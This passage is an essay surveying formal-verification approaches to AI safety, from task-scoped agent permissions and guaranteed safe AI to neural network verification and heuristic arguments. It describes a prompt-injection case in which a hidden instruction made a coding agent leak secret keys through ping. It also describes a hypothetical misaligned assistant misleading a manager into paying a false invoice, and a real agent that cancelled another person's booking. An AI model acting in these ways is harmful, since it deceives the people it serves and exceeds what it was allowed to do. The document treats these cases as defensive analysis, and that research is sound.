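A \$1,000 spending limit is easy to impose on an assistant that buys stationery, but not on one that runs the payroll. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), a year earlier the company would have rejected outright the idea of giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine and had made the company's developers more productive. Moon and Varshney accept that the strength of their guarantee depends on how narrow the interface is. If an agent is permitted to run any command, as many coding agents need to, a proof about permitted actions rules out very little.

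One response is to grant permissions for each task instead of each agent, as Progent does. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send money, which it should do when the user asks it to refund someone but not when the user asks for a summary of the inbox. A fixed policy must either block the refund or allow money to be stolen during the summary. Companies have usually assigned permissions by job role because nobody could reissue an employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that software can do this for agents, because their tasks arrive as text, and that even a very capable agent cannot misuse a password it never received. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends limiting permissions to the current task and adjusting them as the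 task changes.

This reply works for permissions that a task clearly doesn't need, but less well when nobody knows in advance what the task will need. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent looking for a bug cannot list beforehand which files it will have to open, and that a missing software package can make a plan fail if it is fixed at the start, as CaMeL's is. The agent has to be able to revise its plan and permissions, which gives a misaligned model the same opening that an attacker has with Progent. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such revisions. Results on that benchmark therefore probably overstate how well fixed policies would work in open-ended jobs.

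Commercial pressure also favours broad permissions. One developer in the study of practitioners said of the known dangers that "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". The objection is strongest for agents that do varied work with powerful tools. It is much weaker against rules that seldom affect ordinary work, such as a ban on deleting backups, and some of the worst harms come from actions that such rules forbid.

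### People act on what agents say

Suppose the spending limit stops a misaligned assistant from paying \$5,000 to a false supplier. The assistant can instead write to the manager, claiming that the invoice is overdue, and the manager may pay it from another account. The software records no violation because the assistant has only displayed text. Effect exclusivity covers only what an agent does through its tools, so it does not limit what people do because they believe the agent.

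People have already acted on false output from models that were not misaligned. Ng and colleagues cite the New York lawyer who filed a brief containing six court cases invented by ChatGPT, and the Air Canada chatbot that made up a refund policy, for which the airline was held responsible. They argue that software should check claims before anyone relies on them. Looking up each citation would have exposed the invented cases, but it would not have caught a real case that the brief misrepresented. For creative work and other tasks with no checkable standard, they would require a person to approve any irreversible action.

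Requiring approval brings back the same problem if the agent writes the request. Trusted software can take the recipient and amount from the payment itself, so that the agent cannot misstate them, but it cannot verify the agent's reasons for the payment.

### Someone has to write the policy

The coding agent Claude Code once required a person's approval for many commands that could send data to unknown computers, but not for "ping", which checks whether another computer is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and include them in the address it asked ping to find. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker. The policy itself allowed this, so a proof that the software always followed its policy would not have prevented the attack.

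People usually express what they want in ordinary language, such as "don't share sensitive data", but a verifier needs an exact rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that no automatic procedure can confirm with certainty that the rule matches the original request for every action in every situation, because the request's wording is ambiguous. Even if the software enforces the rule perfectly, translating the request into that rule still requires judgement.

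Xiang and colleagues accept that learned models will have to make some of these judgements. They would restrict such a model to narrow questions about structured data, such as whether a proposed policy change is reasonable, and would not let it read raw emails or web pages. They would leave ambiguous matters, such as which emails count as urgent, to the user. Keeping raw text from the model is a good defence against a stranger's instructions, but it does less against misalignment, particularly if the model is another copy of the agent.

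Bhattarai and Vu say the objection they take most seriously is that policies are hard to write. They concede that no program can decide in general whether an arbitrary action is safe. They answer that the software only has to enforce rules people have chosen, and that these rules can err on the side of caution, even if they block some legitimate actions. This is convincing for a few clear prohibitions, but less so for an agent with hundreds of tools, where each cautious rule further limits the work the agent can do.

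The way policies combine can limit the damage from a bad one. In Millstone's system, the owner of the data sets the maximum permissions, and later policies can only narrow them. *AgentKernel* (2026) similarly proposes allowing only what every applicable policy allows. Even a misaligned model could then write policies for individual tasks without exceeding the owner's maximum, although those policies could still block useful work or leave permissions too broad.

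No such ceiling protects the specifications Claude wrote for PocketFlow. Nothing suggests sabotage, but an empty property passed all three checks by accident, and a misaligned model could write one on purpose. The verifier can check a proof without anyone having to trust its author, but a person still has to read the property and decide whether it is the one they wanted. This takes a few minutes for PocketFlow's three limits and would take much longer for a framework with dozens of actions.

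## Proving safety against a model of the world

Software at an agent's boundary can't distinguish good advice from bad, because it has no information about what will happen when someone acts on it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes supplying that information through a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. It also proposes defining which outcomes are acceptable and proving an upper limit on the probability that an AI system causes any other outcome.

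The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, propose a research programme, not a finished system. They argue that safety-critical AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Above some level of risk, they argue, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems meet those standards, and they think tests alone cannot provide the evidence.

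### World model, specification and verifier

*Guaranteed safe AI* has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a precise statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that works out how well the system meets the specification if the world model is right, and produces a proof or a bound that others can check.

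Their formal definition treats the AI system as a policy $\pi$, which chooses each action on the basis of what it has observed and done so far. If $S$ is the set of possible states of the world, $A$ the set of actions and $O$ the set of observations, the three parts are functions:

$$m(s,a)\subseteq\Delta(O\times S),\qquad \psi(\pi,m)\in[0,1],\qquad V_\psi(\pi,m)\subseteq[0,1].$$

For a state $s$ and an action $a$, the world model $m$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. (The symbol $\Delta$ stands for all such distributions.) The specification $\psi$ gives the system a score in that world, for example its highest probability of causing a forbidden outcome. The exact score may be too hard to compute, so the verifier $V_\psi$ gives a range. If the range runs from 0 to 0.00007 and the highest acceptable probability is 0.0001, the system passes.

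The model gives a set of probability distributions because some probabilities are unknown. An engineer may know how often a sensor fails but have no basis for estimating how likely a nurse is to press a certain button. Economists call the second case Knightian uncertainty. For such events, the model lists the possibilities without probabilities, and the guarantee has to hold for every one of them.

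The AI can be a neural network whose decision-making nobody understands, provided the verifier approves the network in advance or checks each output before it takes effect.

### A pump that must not overdose its patient

Suppose an AI controller decides how much painkiller a pump gives a hospital patient each hour, and that more than 10 mg in the body at once is dangerous. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The state $x_k$ is the amount in the body just after dose number $k$, and the forbidden states are those above 10 mg. Over an hour the body removes a share $e_k$ of the drug, and the pump then adds a dose $u_k$:

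$$x_{k+1}=(1-e_k)\,x_k+u_k,\qquad 0.1\le e_k\le 0.3.$$

Patients differ, and the same patient changes from hour to hour, so the world model says only that the share lies between 10% and 30%. For overdoses the worst case is the slowest removal. Ordinary software in the pump therefore keeps a ceiling $b_k$, which starts at zero and follows the rule

$$b_{k+1}=0.9\,b_k+u_k,$$

and it refuses any dose that would take the ceiling above 10.

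The proof takes one line. If the real amount is at or below the ceiling in one hour, then in the next

$$x_{k+1}\le 0.9\,x_k+u_k\le 0.9\,b_k+u_k=b_{k+1}\le 10.$$

The patient starts with none of the drug, so the real amount never passes the ceiling. As long as the model is accurate, no sequence of requests from the controller can cause an overdose. This resembles the \$1,000 spending limit, except that the drug total shrinks over time. But the spending limit concerns numbers in the software's own records, whereas the ceiling is a claim about a human body.

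The claim could be false. The patient's kidneys might fail, or the pump might deliver more than the software ordered. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how to allow for such errors. If the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in each of $n$ steps, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

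With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million per hour and a treatment of 72 hours, the probability of an overdose is at most 0.000072, or about one in 14,000. The formula is valid only if $\varepsilon$ bounds the risk in each hour given that the earlier hours went well. That may not hold, because a patient whose kidneys fail at noon will still have failing kidneys at one o'clock. Adding the hourly risks gives a bound of $n\varepsilon$, which doesn't require this condition and is almost the same here.

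A hospital group that treats 100,000 such patients a year could therefore expect up to seven overdoses a year. If a regulator allowed only one overdose per million treatments, $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about one in 72 million per hour. That figure has to come from medical records and tests of the pump, because the proof cannot supply it.

The ceiling can also leave a patient in pain. Once the software reaches the ceiling of 10 mg, it allows only 1 mg an hour. In a patient whose body removes 30% an hour, the amount settles at 3.3 mg. If the patient needs 5 mg for pain relief, the pump is safe but gives too little. A pump that never gave any drug would also satisfy the specification.

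The developer can add a minimum of 5 mg to the specification, but then no fixed schedule of doses will satisfy it. Keeping the fastest patient at 5 mg takes 1.5 mg an hour, which would bring the slowest to 15 mg, above the 10 mg limit. Measuring the drug level every hour solves this problem. If the reading is 7 mg, between 4.9 and 6.3 mg will remain an hour later, and any dose from 0.1 to 3.7 mg keeps the total between 5 and 10 mg. The guarantee now also depends on the sensor. Unless the developer accepts more risk, better information about the world is often the only way to fix an overcautious model.

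Measurements can also show that the world model is wrong. If the reading is higher than the model allows even at the slowest rate of removal, the pump can stop and alert a nurse. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of monitoring, but point out that some systems cannot safely stop immediately. A self-driving car at speed needs a trustworthy backup controller to stop it safely.

### From no model to every possible world

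Few systems are as simple as the pump, so Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Lowest level | Some levels between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator. 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited. 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | No model; the system is safe in every possible world |
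| Specification (0 to 7) | None | 2: plain language that a black-box AI interprets. 3: handwritten rules for limited properties. 5: parts that AI writes and people audit | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No quantitative guarantee | 2: standard tests. 4: automated attacks. 8: a known bound on how much the search has missed. 9: a sound bound on the probability of failure | A sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

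One system can use world models of different levels. A designer might prove that a sensor works in every possible world but use a much weaker model of how people will respond to its readings. Moon and Varshney's proofs about an agent's software come close to the highest level, since they hold whatever the AI model requests and whatever happens outside the software.

The definition of "guaranteed" is broad enough to include an estimate of the probability of harm that becomes correct only as computing time grows without limit. At any given time the estimate may be too low, so it offers less assurance than the rule of three, which has a stated chance of error. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

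Even an ideal verifier will reject some safe systems. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) restates two classical results of logic: no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, and some safe programs have no proof of safety in a given mathematical theory. A verifier can work within these limits by rejecting anything that comes without a proof. The AI then has to find a system or plan that it can prove safe. Checking the proof is much easier than finding it, and a program that does so takes only a few hundred lines of code.

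### Defining harm

Dalrymple and colleagues use "never give harmful advice" as an example of a rule that is hard to specify. It is much harder to specify than a forbidden drug level, which is one number. Whether advice does harm depends on many kinds of facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. A developer could instead forbid advice that the AI *believes* to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network.

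Their appendix offers a definition of harm based on causal models. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1, and the situation has a default utility $d$, which represents what a person could normally expect. An event harms the person if it leads to outcome $o$ where another event would have led to $o'$, and

$$u(o)<d\qquad\text{and}\qquad u(o)<u(o').$$

Suppose the email assistant recommends a supplier that gives the office manager an outcome worth 0.4, when another supplier would have given 0.7. The advice was harmful if the default is 0.6, but not if the default is 0.3, even though the assistant knew of a better option. Someone has to choose the default and score the outcomes for every kind of advice the assistant might give. Dalrymple and colleagues call the definition a starting point and admit that using it in a complex world model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

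A simpler measure, such as money saved, would be easier to verify. But a measure that tracks what people want under normal conditions may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it (Goodhart's law). For example, a system that optimises for money saved might choose the cheapest supplier, which may be cheap because it is about to go bankrupt.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the whole system is sometimes easier to specify than its parts. Nobody can define which images show a pedestrian, but a rule against hitting one is much easier to write. This works where the harm is physical. They add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal account of what the system should do, so the problem is not unique to theirs. That is true, but a flawed rating in a training set is one influence among many thousands, while a flawed definition in a specification allows everything that falls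 within the flaw without making the proof fail.

### People, viruses and Mars landers

To judge advice by its consequences, the world model also has to predict what the manager will do with it. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and note that such a model would amount to a general AI. They propose instead treating people the way the pump example treats kidneys, by listing what a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This works for a nurse who may press one of three buttons, but a manager who reads a summary might do almost anything, including something disastrous, so the proof would succeed only for an assistant that never wrote anything.

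Biology raises a similar difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an AI that would verify, for any DNA sequence a customer orders, that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound. Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that predicting precisely what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom Dalrymple and colleagues thank for feedback, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

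A reader of Dickson's essay replied that the actual proposal was narrower. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, and proving that doesn't require simulating bodies. The reader is right that this version is feasible, but it guarantees much less, because a machine that blocks every sequence on a list will still make a dangerous one that isn't on it. The paper contains both versions, and Dickson's objection is decisive only against the ambitious one.

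Dickson's broader complaint is that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could show that the program was free of certain internal faults, but not that the rover would land. One analysis Dickson cites attributed about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, and the proof did not reduce the rest. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, written by an advocate of such methods, makes the same distinction: a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

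The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. Dalrymple and colleagues point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. Dickson replies that structural engineers produce estimates, not guarantees, and that advocates of guaranteed safe AI mostly hope to prove failure rates of zero. But Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows a bound above zero, and calculating a bound like the pump's one in 14,000 is closer to what bridge engineers do. The history of bridges supports calculating risk from an explicit model with a margin for error, but it doesn't support the hope of certainty.

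Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, which a world model merely makes explicit. This is their best reply, because a regulator can dispute an explicit assumption. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, whereas a safety bound has to cover everything that might go wrong. An auditor also couldn't use a model that exists only inside an AI's weights.

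### Tegmark and Omohundro: building up from physics

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a bolder case in 2023, in a paper whose subtitle calls provably safe systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. In Dalrymple and colleagues' summary, Tegmark and Omohundro would start from the laws of physics, which are completely reliable in the conditions where AI systems operate, and build models of larger things from models of smaller ones. Where possible, they would replace neural networks with conventional programs that do the same job and a verifier can check.

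They would also extend the proofs to hardware, since attackers have broken into verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips. Each sensor, memory and processor would come with a proof that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Larger devices would combine these parts and inherit their proofs. Some of these products require little knowledge of the world, such as an AI chip that provably works only in a certain place or stops working after a certain date. Omohundro has since described the aim much as a cryptographer would, saying that designers should specify a class of adversaries and prove that none of them can violate the stated safety criteria.

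Dickson doubts that a buyer could ever use such a proof. Even if a proof about a DNA synthesiser is correct, the buyer has to know that their machine is the one the proof describes, with no altered wiring or hidden entrance. Tamper-evident hardware is meant to solve this problem, but someone must still inspect the factory. A customer using a chatbot on a remote server cannot inspect anything.

### Russell and the acceptable level of risk

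The pump's bound is useful only if someone has decided how many overdoses are acceptable. Dalrymple, Russell and colleagues want society to make that decision, ideally through public deliberation. It could be expressed as a risk curve, which sets a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. A regulator might tolerate one mild overdose in 10,000 treatments but only one death in 10 million. The developer would have to list every assumption behind its claim to stay below the curve, and the regulator could challenge any of them. Regulators of other dangerous industries already work this way.

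Russell's research suggests a way to avoid writing down everything people want. In a cooperative game he developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others, a person and an AI share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The AI does best if it watches, asks and accepts correction. A developer could then try to prove that the AI benefits the person without first defining benefit. The proof would need an accurate model of how people's behaviour reveals their preferences, so part of the difficulty moves from writing the specification to building the world model.

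### Bengio's cautious predictor

Bengio's proposal deals with the case where nobody knows which world model is right. The system would keep many theories $T$ and weigh each by its probability given the data $D$. Computing those probabilities exactly is infeasible, but a neural network can learn to approximate them, and the approximation should improve with more training.

A short calculation shows how this could bound harm. Suppose theory $T$ gives a proposed action a probability $h_T$ of causing harm. The average over all theories is

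$$\bar h=\sum_T P(T\mid D)\,h_T.$$

If the true theory has weight $w$, it contributes $w$ times the true probability of harm to this sum, and the other terms cannot be negative. The true probability is therefore at most $\bar h/w$. If the average is one in 10,000 and the true theory has at least a tenth of the weight, the true probability is at most one in 1,000. But nobody can observe $w$, and if the true theory is missing from the list, $w$ is zero and there is no bound.

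Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe the current version, called Scientist AI. Its core is a Predictor, a model trained to estimate what the evidence supports rather than to bring about outcomes. A separate agent proposes actions, the Predictor estimates their likely benefits and harms, and ordinary software compares the estimates with fixed thresholds. If an action exceeds a threshold, the system refers it to a person or replaces it with a safer action.

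Two features of the training are meant to keep the Predictor honest. Training does not reward forecasts for their effects after deployment, so the Predictor has no incentive to manipulate anyone. The training data also record who made each claim. A company's statement that its product is safe counts as evidence that the company said so, and the Predictor must assess separately whether the product is safe.

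Lu and Bengio describe an incident that shows what such a check might add. An Australian asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the front of the queue. The user asked the agent to undo this, but it could not restore the booking. A rule against cancelling other people's reservations would have prevented this, but someone would have had to think of that rule beforehand, whereas a Predictor would need only the more general knowledge that people dislike losing their places.

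Their article does not prove a bound on harm. The Scientist AI it describes has, in Dalrymple and colleagues' terms, a learned world model and a numerical threshold, but no verifier to show that the estimates are right.

### How Safeguarded AI changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. It began in mid-2024 with three strands: tools for writing world models and checking proofs, specialised AI to use those tools, and applications in areas such as energy grids and supply chains. If it succeeded, the programme was supposed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

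The programme dropped the second strand in November 2025. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations, and that general-purpose AI would probably soon have the skills the programme had planned to develop. The £18 million set aside for the second strand went to the tools.

ARIA later cancelled the next funding call for physical applications as well. According to the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, this was because events had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If anyone can obtain an equally capable model that doesn't have to go through a gatekeeper, the proofs protect only those who choose to use them. Existing projects could finish, including one that had interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and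 built mathematical models of how the chains work.

Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Nora Ammann now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, she writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One project it funds is Keystone, which *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes as an attempt to build verified software for running language models, so that customers who share a chip cannot read each other's data.

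These aims are worthwhile but need much less of a world model than the original plan did. A firewall's specification, for example, has to cover messages and permissions, but not bodies or economies. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write verified software, but adds that this does not replace work on the safety of the AI itself.

ARIA attributes its change of course to timing and politics, so the change is not evidence that the original idea was impossible. Ammann still hopes to reach medical devices, transport and energy, either before the programme ends in late 2027 or afterwards. Nobody could write a counterpart to the pump's ceiling by hand for a neural network that controls a power grid, so the programme's researchers want to train a second network to find one and then check the result with simple, trusted software. For models of climate or epidemics, Ammann suggests that the aim may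 have to shift from proving a model correct to proving it consistent. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an Oxford theory project on certifying AI agents "in the world" as still active.

Automated proof has progressed faster than Dickson expected. A comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argued that AI theorem provers were improving rapidly, and they have since improved a great deal. But Dickson had granted that AI would help with proofs and thought the hard part was the models and specifications. Ammann agrees, arguing that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit. Dickson also raised the problem of matching a proof to a real machine, which Ammann lists among the programme's open questions.

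The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a newer nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, hopes to find better definitions. Its founders are the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on undetectable backdoors showed one limit of testing, and Vinod Vaikuntanathan, together with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start it. They take cryptography as their model. Codes used to be improvised, broken and patched, until researchers defined security precisely and invented schemes that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. RESI wants to do the same for AI safety, and also to prove which goals are unattainable. It has not yet settled its working groups or their topics. Cryptographers had an advantage because the messages and signatures they wanted to protect were already strings of symbols, unlike the harm that bad advice does to an office manager.

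## Proving properties of the trained network

Because the pump's doses had a ceiling, no one needed to know anything about the neural network that requested them. Nobody has an equivalent for bad advice, so a developer might try to prove something about the network itself. A trained network is a fixed list of numbers and a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so once someone has defined "worse", the statement "no email makes this assistant recommend the worse supplier" is either true or false. A proof of it would protect the office manager from bad advice that no rule about actions can prevent.

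### Checking every input in a region

Neural network verification proves statements of the form

$$\forall x\in X:\ \psi(f(x)),$$

where $f$ is the network, $X$ is a set of inputs and $\psi$ is the required property of the output. Researchers most often study local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a given one. A test checks one input, while a proof covers all the inputs in the region, even if there are infinitely many.

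*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains the usual method, bound propagation. A verification tool starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values each layer can produce. Suppose two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, simple interval arithmetic gives a range of −4 to 4, but the true range is −2 to 2 because the total is twice the first input. The wider range is safe to use because it contains every possible value, but the tool can't use it to prove that the output stays below 3.

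This slack grows from layer to layer. Better tools track how each value depends on the original inputs, which takes far more memory. If the bounds are still too loose, a complete tool splits the region into parts and checks each one. The number of parts can grow exponentially, and the problem is NP-complete for networks that use the most common kind of artificial neuron, so no known method is fast in every case.

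An annual competition shows what the tools can do. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
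|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around some paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice obeys set rules over ranges of flight conditions | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same label when every pixel changes slightly | 127 | 33 | 40 |
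| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one pixel and all of them change | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance results are the closest to a useful safety guarantee. The networks have only five inputs, which describe the aircraft's situation, so a region can cover a meaningful range of flight conditions. Early proof attempts took up to several days, and some never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes each.

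The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger than the vision transformers, but transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain operations that are harder to bound tightly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 transformer properties. However, the benchmark's designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" would get the same result. On other problems, ACT received ten penalties for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

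Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. One competition network classified 83.5% of images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answers for 66.0% of images were both correct and robust to very small changes. For a network of the same design trained to withstand changes four times larger, these figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. Two researchers built the 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, and the tool received no penalties. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided a network's weights between two processors, which reduced peak memory use by more than a third in some tests without loosening the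 bounds. These are substantial improvements, but the networks in the competition are still far smaller than a modern language model.

### Randomized smoothing

Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, developed a guarantee that works for a classifier of any size because it does not require bounds on the network's internal values. It applies to a new classifier, built from the original one as follows:

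1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise, with standard deviation $s$, to every pixel value.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy and return the most common label.
3. Use the counts to calculate a lower bound $p_A$ on the probability of that label and an upper bound $p_B$ on the probability of any other.
4. Calculate the radius

$$R=\frac{s}{2}\big(Q(p_A)-Q(p_B)\big),$$

where $Q$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Any change to the original image smaller than $R$, measured as straight-line distance in the space of pixel values, leaves the most common label the same.

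The proof works because moving the image by a distance $r$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $r$, and the old and new clouds overlap. For any network, the probability of the top label is therefore at least $N(Q(p_A)-r/s)$, and the probability of any other label is at most $N(Q(p_B)+r/s)$, where $N$ is the normal distribution function. The top label stays ahead as long as the first bound exceeds the second, which is true when $r<R$.

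With $s=0.5$, $p_A=0.99$ and $p_B=0.01$, the values of $Q$ are 2.33 and −2.33, so

$$R=0.25\times 4.65\approx 1.16.$$

At that distance both bounds equal one half.

The theorem is exact, but $p_A$ is an estimate from samples, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If about 690 noisy copies all receive the same label, $p_A$ is at least 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. With 100,000 copies in agreement, the radius rises only to about 1.9, so increasing it further soon takes a very large number of samples.

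A standard image for this task has 150,528 values, each scaled between 0 and 1. Within a radius of 1.16, an attacker can change any one value completely, or change all of them by 0.003, less than one step on the usual 255-step brightness scale. Cohen and colleagues certified a classifier as correct on 49% of test images for every change smaller than 0.5.

### Small changes and arbitrary text

An attacker who writes to the office manager's assistant can add whole paragraphs. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a verifier can draw a small region around those numbers. But tokens correspond to isolated points, so a region small enough to verify may contain no other email, only combinations of numbers that no email produces. If the attacker can add 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible additions. If any of them fools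 the model, the property is false for a region that contains them all.

Local robustness is also the wrong property for most text. "Send the March invoice" and "Don't send the March invoice" differ by one word, but the assistant should respond to them differently.

For the sentence classifiers in the competition, the designers took sentences, such as questions about whether a chatbot is human, and generated paraphrases of each one. A language model converted every paraphrase into 30 numbers, and the designers drew the smallest box containing each set of numbers. A proof shows that the classifier gives the right answer throughout the box. This covers the paraphrases used to draw the box and any other sentence that falls inside it, but nobody has a list of those other sentences. The proof takes the 30 numbers as given, so it doesn't cover the much larger language model that produced them.

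The shape of the region also matters. In experiments on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) found that regions fitted to sets of five paraphrases revealed differences between parts of the model that a region of equal width in every direction did not. Fitting regions this way makes proofs about paraphrases more informative, but an attacker can also use inputs that aren't paraphrases.

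### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set out to prove how accurate a model is over all its inputs, not just near one input. They trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers, each with about 8,000 parameters, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove a model's accuracy by trying them all, but this is infeasible for larger models.

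The researchers first worked out how the models solved the task. Each time a number's value goes up by one, the attention a model gives it grows about 3.4 times. The model then copies the numbers it attends to, so it usually outputs the largest. This explanation makes most of the individual checks unnecessary. For example, one proof checks only sequences with at most three different numbers and uses those results to bound the model's performance on the rest.

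| Proof | Knowledge used | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | How the model divides into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | How each path works as well | 2 million | 70.2% |

The proved accuracy falls because the explanation leaves out small, apparently random parts of the network. A proof has to assume that these parts combine in the worst way, even if they nearly cancel out in practice. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained error as a key obstacle. In a network with many layers, the worst-case error can quickly grow so large that the proof establishes nothing.

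Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues followed up with networks trained to combine permutations of five objects, but these were still very small, with one hidden layer. They proved at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than brute force. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations, since a more faithful account of a network gives a tighter bound. Judging explanations may be the method's most practical use for now.

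Even a proof of this kind would not rule out deception. A proof of 99.9% accuracy on the largest-number task would allow errors on about 17,000 inputs, all of which could contain a particular cue.

### Estimating what sampling never sees

ARC, which used backdoors as a model of deceptive alignment, has also proposed replacing worst-case assumptions with *heuristic arguments*. An estimate made this way starts from the assumption that quantities inside a network are unrelated, and is revised when someone finds a connection between them.

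Suppose the email assistant leaks records only when two internal signals are both strong, and each is strong on one email in 100,000. Without knowing how the signals are related, researchers can prove only that the assistant leaks on at most one email in 100,000, because the signals might always coincide. A heuristic argument would treat the signals as independent and give an estimate of one in ten billion. If a researcher then showed that the same phrase triggers both signals, the estimate would rise to one in 100,000. Researchers can therefore use partial understanding that would be too weak for a proof, but the estimate can be far too low if they miss a connection between the signals.

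ARC tested related ideas in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). For a model $M$, a distribution of inputs $D$ and a check $C$ on the output, the task is to estimate

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[C(M(x))=1\big]$$

when the output is so rare that sampling would almost certainly miss it. The researchers used transformers with up to four layers and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice.

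Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two ways to estimate how often a model will output a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that favour the token, then gives each success less weight the more the search over-represented that input. Activation extrapolation records the network's internal values on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them and uses it to estimate how often the token would score highest. In a comparison, both did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. This result is slightly disappointing for alignment because importance sampling, unlike extrapolation, has to find inputs that produce the failure.

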